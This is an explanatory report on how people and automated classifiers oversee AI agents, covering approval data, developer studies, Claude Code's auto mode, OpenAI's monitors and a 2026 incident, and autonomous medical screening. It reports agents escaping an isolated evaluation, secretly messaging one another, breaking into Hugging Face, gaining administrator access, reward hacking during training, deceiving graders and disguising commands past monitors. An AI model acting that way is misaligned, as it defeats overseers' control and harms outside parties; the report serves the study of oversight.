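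Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Like a Waymo car's requests for advice, these questions don't alert people to mistakes the agent makes confidently.

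#### Tool calls through the API

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million, and a deleted database can matter more than thousands of harmless file searches.

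The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when there was none. A conversation can contain a human's words without any human steering it, for instance when the agent is moderating messages. However, an agent that appears to work alone may have its work reviewed later by someone Anthropic cannot see.

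Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users may also give agents the harder tasks, though Anthropic cannot measure a user's experience through the API.

The sample covers one company's models over a few months. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and jobs with many small steps count more heavily than jobs that need only a few calls. Software is unusually easy to check, since people can run it, test it and compare versions before release. A lawyer reviewing a contract drafted by an agent has no test suite to run, so programmers' habits may not carry over to other professions.

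### What 17 developers did

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) directly asked developers how they supervise agents. They interviewed 17 people for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. The researchers worked at Microsoft and recruited 12 of the participants there, partly because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality agreements.

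Developers did much of their supervision before a run. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. Some drafted a plan with the agent and corrected it several times, or wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. One developer's lesson from experience was "do not completely go hands-off." Others kept the default settings.

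During a run, developers rarely watched the agent in real time, and most never proactively checked its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking too long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so a developer might stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

These interviews are evidence against the idea that people who stop approving each action start monitoring instead. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the developers mostly gave agents small, quick tasks with little to watch, and the interviews predate most of Anthropic's data by several months. People can also interrupt an agent without watching it continuously. Someone who glances over, finds the agent still running and stops it would appear in Anthropic's figures as an active user.

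The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work. They compared the old and new versions of each file, ran tests, or had another model assess the code. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several found the agent's code hard to understand because they hadn't written it, and each correction meant reviewing everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

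Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers took to get through this work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything that seemed wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and that seems fair for work that a programmer can undo. If she skims and misses a bug, she can restore the old version of the file, but that won't recover a customer's data if the agent has deleted the only copy.

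The last shortcut is the most troubling because it removes scrutiny where the person is least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

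### A correct answer by the wrong method

A second field study shows what can go wrong when people rely on test results. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a team in a computational biology laboratory and talked with its members, including the lead researcher, Ryo. The team's biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

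Before a run, the team wrote a task it could repeat with different agents, fixed the conditions and decided how close an answer had to be to count as correct. It did not watch the agents continuously while they worked. Afterwards, it examined their outputs and the records of their actions.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method was to calculate the averages for each fly and then average them across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, but its answer passed because that fly's speeds happened to be close enough to the group's average to fall within the permitted margin. The team found this when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

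A developer who takes a passing test as proof would have accepted this answer. The shortcut could fail on the next set of flies, and the developer couldn't tell that from the number alone.

Ryo also showed Passi and Singh a quicker check, which a scientist could use while an analysis is under way. An agent had to decide when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has already gone wrong, and the scientist can see that at a glance instead of reading through a long record of the agent's actions.

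Some mistakes don't show up in the graph. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

Users can instead read the full record, but this takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

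The laboratory's staff had an advantage over most users because finding the agents' mistakes was their job. Scientists who only wanted the average speed of some flies would have had less reason to check a plausible result.

### Auto mode: a classifier instead of prompts

If people approve nearly everything, a program may be better at deciding what to approve. Anthropic introduced such a program in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August the program became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans, though users who had already chosen another default could keep theirs. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

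Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, which is a language model that decides whether to allow them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.
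3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully and may let it through after all.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code on their own computer. If the agent also tries to delete the copies on a shared server, the classifier should stop it, because the request was vague and the deletion would be permanent. A separate check screens web pages and other material for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions meant to take over the agent.

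#### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Type of error | Actions tested | Quick check alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an ordinary action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowing an action that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowing an artificial attempt to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful second stage makes the tool much less annoying but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, because it comes from real sessions in which an agent overstepped. It is also the least certain, since it represents about nine of 52 actions and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

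In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic could not find a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

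In the earlier example, a classifier with these rates would wrongly block about four of the 1,000 actions and have about a five-in-six chance of stopping the harmful one. The programmer would read few prompts, if any. This is a large improvement for someone who had turned off permission checks, but Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action.

#### The August evaluations

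Few people seem to review that carefully. When Anthropic ran the classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 and missed 110, so requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have added very little.

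Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the most dangerous tasks may be more common in the manual group.

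Two outside organisations tested how well the system resists deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a similar review mode in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, though OpenAI has since updated that mode.

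This result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. Even with no permission checks at all, attacks against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show little about what the classifier adds. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older Claude model. Attacks designed specifically for auto mode might succeed more often.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. This approach doesn't rely on a decision by a person or a classifier at the moment of action, but an agent without access to the company's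 systems can't do much of the company's work.

Other companies are making the same change. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode.

Some firms now plan for the user to be away. Anthropic reports that Nuro, one of the driverless-car companies that Senator Markey questioned, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. The agents have no operator overnight, but auto mode's classifier monitors them and can block their actions, much like Saunders and colleagues' Blocker.

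### Does agent design weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires, or, in their words, "Oversight degrades the overseer." The argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them.
2. Faced with one prompt after another, people fall back on quick, habitual judgements and approve without much thought.
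3. Over time they lose practice at the work itself, and newcomers may never learn it, so they become worse at recognising mistakes.
4. Developers treat approval as a sign of success and may use it to train the next model. Agents then learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that a tired person will approve.

The tester study and the 7,230-word log support the first two steps well. The third is plausible but rests largely on evidence from other settings, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The developers who struggled to read an agent's code were unfamiliar with that code, which is different from having lost the skill to write it. Mitchell and colleagues present the last step as a potential feedback loop, not one observed in an agent. The simulated robot hand that learned to fool its raters is a precedent, although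 it fooled them through the camera angle, not because they were tired.

Samir Passi, one of the three people who wrote the paper, also worked on both field studies. The agreement between the paper and the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had reached the same view.

#### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to put effort back into the decisions that matter and remove it from the rest. An agent could ask the programmer to write down her own choice before showing its recommendation, so that she doesn't simply agree with it. It could complete a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Before an important action, it could offer alternatives instead of a single "approve" button. Programs could check whatever doesn't need human judgement.

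Employers could also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI to keep their skills. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval, and nobody should have output targets that penalize careful review.

An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. The experiment with 1,053 testers was in effect such a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without supervising better.

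Auto mode fits part of this programme, since it asks the user to make fewer decisions. But it does nothing to keep her engaged between them. If the agent works alone for an hour and the classifier then blocks three actions in a row, she has to take over at a difficult moment with little idea of what came before. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants. Asking the user to agree a plan at the start would help her more at that point than fifty earlier prompts would have.

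#### Three opposing views

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust, and that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Anthropic's figures suggest that users do adapt, by approving fewer actions individually and interrupting more often, but it is less clear that this makes them better overseers.

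Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, which is that better tools will solve the problem by explaining what agents do. Several of their remedies are tools. But explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no interface can give an overworked employee more time. The laboratory's graph of leg movements supports both sides, because it was far more useful than a full log but depended on a biologist who knew how flies walk.

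The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably align AI systems, meaning make them do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require. Training on human preferences won't be enough if the people giving the feedback are tired and prefer answers that sound confident.

The August experiment raises a more awkward objection, that a machine may be better than a person at approving individual actions. The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Rested, trained overseers with fewer prompts might close some of that gap, but they would have to improve enormously to match the classifier. Human attention is easier to justify for decisions the classifier handles poorly, such as whether the user really consented to a deletion or whether the plan makes sense.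 Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people are still willing to use their judgement on such decisions.

### What the developer can see

How much a developer knows about the way people supervise its agents depends on how it supplies the model. Anthropic knows most about Claude Code, where it can connect the requests in a session and measure how long the agent runs, how often users interrupt and how many prompts they refuse. It can also act on what it learns, as it did when it changed the default for new sessions. Privacy rules limit what its staff can read, and its comparison of harmful sessions used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Developers can observe their own employees' agents more closely, but only while the monitors are running, as OpenAI found.

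Anthropic sees much less of what an agent does when a company runs it through the API. If a company builds an invoice agent on Claude, Anthropic receives the model's request to make a payment, but it may not be able to tell whether a clerk must approve the payment, whether the payment goes through, or whether the whole exchange is a test. Anthropic also cannot reliably connect separate API requests into one session, so it cannot trace a mistake from its cause to its consequences.

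Its analysis also leaves out groups of similar actions that come from too few customers, to protect their privacy. An unusual and dangerous use by a single company could therefore be missing from the results.

Some developers release a model's weights, the parameters adjusted in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Users' requests then never reach the developer, and the developer cannot count interruptions, change a default setting or add a classifier to copies already in use. The developer can publish safety software with the model, but whoever runs the model can remove that software. A company that operates an agent using the model may keep detailed logs, but the developer sees them only if the company shares them.

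## OpenAI's research runs and the monitors that were not running

OpenAI's employees use coding agents too, and the company can record everything these agents do. In March 2026 it described an AI model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) that monitors them. After a session ends, the monitor reads what the agent saw, what it did and its chain of thought. Serious cases go to a person for review within 30 minutes.

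OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor flagged every problem that employees reported on their own, and some that nobody reported. For example, it caught agents disguising commands to get them past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming, in which an agent secretly works towards its own goals.

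Matching the employees' reports is a modest achievement, because people report only what they notice. An agent that hid its conduct well could escape both the employees and the monitor, so a harder test would use attacks designed to avoid detection. A monitor might also be lenient towards an agent that runs on the same model. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several models, including older ones, read each session.

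A session has no operator unless the employee who started it is watching. This monitor could only report an action, whereas the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can block one. A half-hour delay may be tolerable for a short coding session whose changes can be undone, but it is a bigger problem for an evaluation that runs for days. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's evaluations had no such monitor.

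### What staff saw and what they decided

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

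The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission | The warning leads to no effective response |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
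| 5 July | After an internal service fails, another alert leads responders to evidence that someone has taken control of it | They take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns that Hugging Face has disclosed a break-in | It asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
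| 20 July | Investigators find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, after one alert and before another. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's announcement that something had happened there, and at first treated itself as a possible victim.

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders had already found that the agents were communicating through a service meant for something else, and they could recommend stopping the run. OpenAI's account records their advice but gives no reason for it. One possible reason is that a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so alerts are easy to dismiss.

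By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had seen agents communicating when they shouldn't have been. But the leaders handling that day's alert did not understand that the agents had built themselves a message board, or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security breach, closed the known hole, and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI as a company had most of the knowledge it needed, but the people making the decision lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access to it.

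OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) than in the technical report published with it. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post uses "should" instead of "could".

Stopping the agents was also slow. In the hours between the alert of 19 July and the first shutdowns, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using that family of models by 23 July, but six days later it found another version still running and shut that down too. To shut a model down completely, overseers need to know everywhere it is running, as well as have the authority to stop it.

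### Why the tests had fewer safeguards than the product

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. In its products, classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests, but a model that refuses to attack a practice target would score zero on ExploitGym regardless of its ability. OpenAI wanted to measure the model's maximum capability so that it could choose suitable protections before a release. During the test, the company relied on isolation to contain the model's actions.

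That explains the missing classifiers but not the missing monitors. A monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't change its score, so OpenAI could have measured the model's full ability and monitored it at the same time. OpenAI says it didn't because it had historically aimed its monitoring mainly at employees' coding agents and less at research workloads. Before the incident, monitors covered many of its large reinforcement learning runs and what it now calls "a significant majority" of internal coding use, a less precise description than March's 99.9%. They did not cover the evaluations where the break-in occurred.

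The research runs lacked other protections too. Customers' agents run with standing instructions to stay within bounds, and OpenAI recommends a mode in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. The comparison is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that a customer's agent had considerably more protection than the more dangerous one in the laboratory.

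A developer that concentrates its checks on releases will tend to make this mistake. The research model, which only a few employees used, was never going to reach customers, so no release decision would have forced anyone to ask whether it was safe. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already reviewed companies instead of individual releases. It asked participants for their most capable internal models and for information on how they monitored their own use of AI.

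#### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims in retrospect that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents set up their main message board on 8 July, more than two days before the breach, and wrote openly about what they were doing.

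This claim calls for caution, partly because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, at least for its review of past runs. A system that finds a known incident in old records may do less well with a new one. The claim also covers only paging the security team. The response would have depended on the people who were paged, and on 27 June people had received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue.

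### Behaviour that training had rewarded

Conduct like the agents' in July had already appeared in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and submitted the copy. The automatic grader gave this a high reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no such function. It gave itself extra powers over the computer, changed the time and also received a reward.

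The grader judged the result, which looked right. A person reading either record would probably have objected to the method, but OpenAI found the pattern only after the incident, when it used AI models to search millions of past training and test episodes. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they had no legitimate reason to access. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

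OpenAI points out that acceptable shortcuts are hard to distinguish from unacceptable ones, because developers often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts they did not expect. That is a fair point about an agent that finds a quicker way to sort a list, but a much less fair one about an agent that breaks into a part of the computer it was not given access to.

Some tasks were also impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent with no reward for giving up will keep looking for another way to complete the task, and OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent. OpenAI is now adding graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

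This makes the late-May warning more important, because the agents the team saw misbehaving then were still in training, and what they learned could shape later versions.

### Who can pause a run now

OpenAI now requires monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra models, the rule extends to every use with tools, including ordinary work by employees. An alert should pass through these steps:

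1. A monitor finds worrying reasoning or actions.
2. The system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
3. The people paged investigate, and may end the experiment straight away.
4. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If the system meets its target and the responders use all the time they are allowed, a serious problem could continue for about an hour after the monitor finds it. That is a long time for a fast agent, but short compared with the days that passed in July between the first messages and the break-in.

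Besides changing the speed of the response, the last step requires staff to have a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The responders of 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so they should have paused the evaluation if the new rule had applied and the alert had counted as serious. Much still depends on how responders interpret "false", because someone who decides that hacking is normal in a hacking test could dismiss a correct alert within five minutes.

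OpenAI is also building tools that can halt all runs of a given type or agent at once, and writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. The power to restart runs deserves as much attention as the power to stop them, because in July the evaluations resumed before anyone in charge understood what had gone wrong.

#### The person who receives the alert

An automated monitor can read far more than people can, and it doesn't get bored at three in the morning. But even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real trouble is rare. Suppose it reads 100,000 sessions a day, of which ten contain something serious. It catches nine of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others:

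real alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.001 = about 100

share of alerts that are real = 9 / 109 = about 8%

If each alert takes 30 minutes to investigate, the 109 alerts take 54.5 hours, enough to occupy more than two people around the clock. About eleven of every twelve would be false. The responders would be like a programmer facing one approval prompt after another, and Anthropic's tester study suggests how people tend to respond in that situation. These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate why OpenAI pages responders only for the most serious alerts. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one session in 10,000, there would be about 19 alerts a day, and nearly half would be real. But a less sensitive monitor usually misses more real problems.

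Pausing a run can also idle expensive computers and delay colleagues' work, so a responder who has paused several runs unnecessarily may hesitate to pause another. OpenAI can reduce this hesitation by not penalising staff for being too cautious. It plans to have software end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and eventually to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems. Full automation would eliminate the slowest step, waiting for a person to respond, but that person might have noticed that the monitor was wrong.

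The monitor also depends on agents recording their reasoning honestly. OpenAI found that the agents wrote explicitly about trying to deceive the graders, which made the attempts easy to catch. Giving graders access to the chain of thought, as OpenAI accidentally did, risks making such attempts harder to catch.

Accounts also differ on whether agents altered the records of their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. These statements may both be true if they concern different records, but a responder with half an hour to decide needs to know which record to trust.

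### Safety cases for training runs

Monitoring addresses problems after a run has started. OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case before continuing a large run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as the 30-minute rule does once a run is under way.

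An argument of this kind breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can test. Apollo Research, which is now assessing OpenAI's models, provides a useful example. To judge whether a model might secretly work against its developer, it will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
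- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence from OpenAI's research model would have counted heavily against a similar safety case. Training had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and the monitors that might have detected their reasoning were not running during the evaluation. But OpenAI learned what training had rewarded only by looking for it afterwards, so a safety case written in May from the evidence available then might have looked sound.

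The model that a run will produce does not exist when the run begins, so the safety case has to rest on earlier models, smaller experiments and the strength of the safeguards, and then be revised as training proceeds. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the new protections.

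Someone must also be willing to reject the case. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. Both groups can ask hard questions, but an outsider has less to lose if the answers delay a model.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did in the July incident. OpenAI set the scope of their review and excluded its own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training, so the only account of who received which warning, and what they decided, comes from OpenAI.

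The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. It admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

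In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic reported its first steps on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

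OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test the claims about subversion. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test the monitors again. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

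CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the system during a review that ended in August, and that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

Critics say that the November programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, but if such an employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments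 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also limit what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme does not give them the access that Altman pledged.

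The restrictions on talking to staff seem the most serious, given what happened in the summer. An assessor with model checkpoints and training records might have discovered that agents were breaking their limits, but would probably have had to talk to employees or read their messages to learn that a team had noticed this in May, or that on-call staff had let the run continue in June. The Decoder reports that METR lists staff interviews among the things independent investigators need, along with full transcripts and the ability to run the models involved.

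A company has legitimate reasons to be careful, since an assessor could take its secrets to a rival. But OpenAI already reduces that risk by requiring assessors to work in a secure environment on its premises, which doesn't limit whom they may talk to.

By the end of November, the pledges had produced more access than findings. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027. The assessors can report that a monitor fails or that a run looks dangerous, but OpenAI's own staff still decide whether to pause, under the procedures the company has described.

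## Medical systems that decide without a clinician

Medical device regulators have for decades required evidence before a device is used, much as OpenAI's safety cases are meant to supply evidence before a run starts. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician checking the result. Utah is instead gathering evidence while patients use a system that renews prescriptions. Doctors review the system's decisions, and the state plans to reduce that review as evidence builds up.

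### IDx-DR: from photograph to referral

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, often without early symptoms, and many patients miss the regular examinations that would reveal it. IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, moves the examination to the clinic where patients already go for diabetes care:

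1. A member of the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice with a special camera.
2. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough and asks for new ones if they aren't.
3. It looks for signs of damage, such as small haemorrhages, and combines them into one result.
4. If the result is positive for more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it is negative, the patient comes back for another test in 12 months.

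Patients whose eyes the staff cannot photograph well also go to a specialist, a fallback much like a driverless taxi's stop at the roadside.

The primary care doctor acts on the software's result but usually cannot read a retinal photograph, so she cannot usefully oversee the software. She can still refer a patient with a negative result if, for instance, the patient has blurred vision, but she cannot assess the retina herself. A specialist will discover a false alarm, but if the software wrongly clears a patient, probably nobody will look again for a year.

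#### The trial that replaced the second opinion

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the evidence behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider pictures and a scan of each retina, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images.

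Complete results were available for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The trial deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. After correcting for this, Abràmoff and colleagues put the sensitivity (the share of diseased patients flagged) at 87.2% and the specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) at 90.7%. Both beat the targets set in advance, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. With so few diseased participants, though, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%. Abràmoff founded the company, which also paid for the trial, so the outside graders and preset targets were important safeguards against bias.

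At these rates, the number of mistakes depends on how common the disease is. If 100 of 1,000 patients have it, the software flags 87 of them and misses 13. It also flags 84 of the 900 healthy patients (9.3%).

| Share of patients with the disease | Correct referrals | Missed cases | False referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 35 | 5 | 89 |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 |
| 24% (as in the trial) | 209 | 31 | 71 |

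At 10%, about half the referrals are unnecessary. That is tolerable when an unnecessary referral takes an afternoon at the eye clinic and a missed case may lead to some loss of sight, as long as there are enough specialists to see everyone.

#### A fixed algorithm, narrow use and a liable maker

A trial can replace an overseer only while the product remains the one that was tested. The company froze the algorithm before the trial, so it does not learn from the patients it screens, and any change that could significantly affect its performance needs a new FDA review. Freezing the algorithm avoids the problem Saunders and colleagues found in Pong, where an agent that kept learning forgot what it had learned about danger.

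The FDA also limited which patients the system may screen. Patients must be at least 22, with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent vision loss. Pregnant women are excluded because the disease can advance quickly in pregnancy. The software detects only retinopathy, so a negative result does not rule out glaucoma.

In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, Tobey and Char argue that the maker of such a system should accept liability for harm when clinics use it as intended. The company has done so and carries malpractice insurance. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone by placing blame on the party that controls the software rather than on the nearest doctor. However, liability does little for a patient whose disease the system missed until someone finds it.

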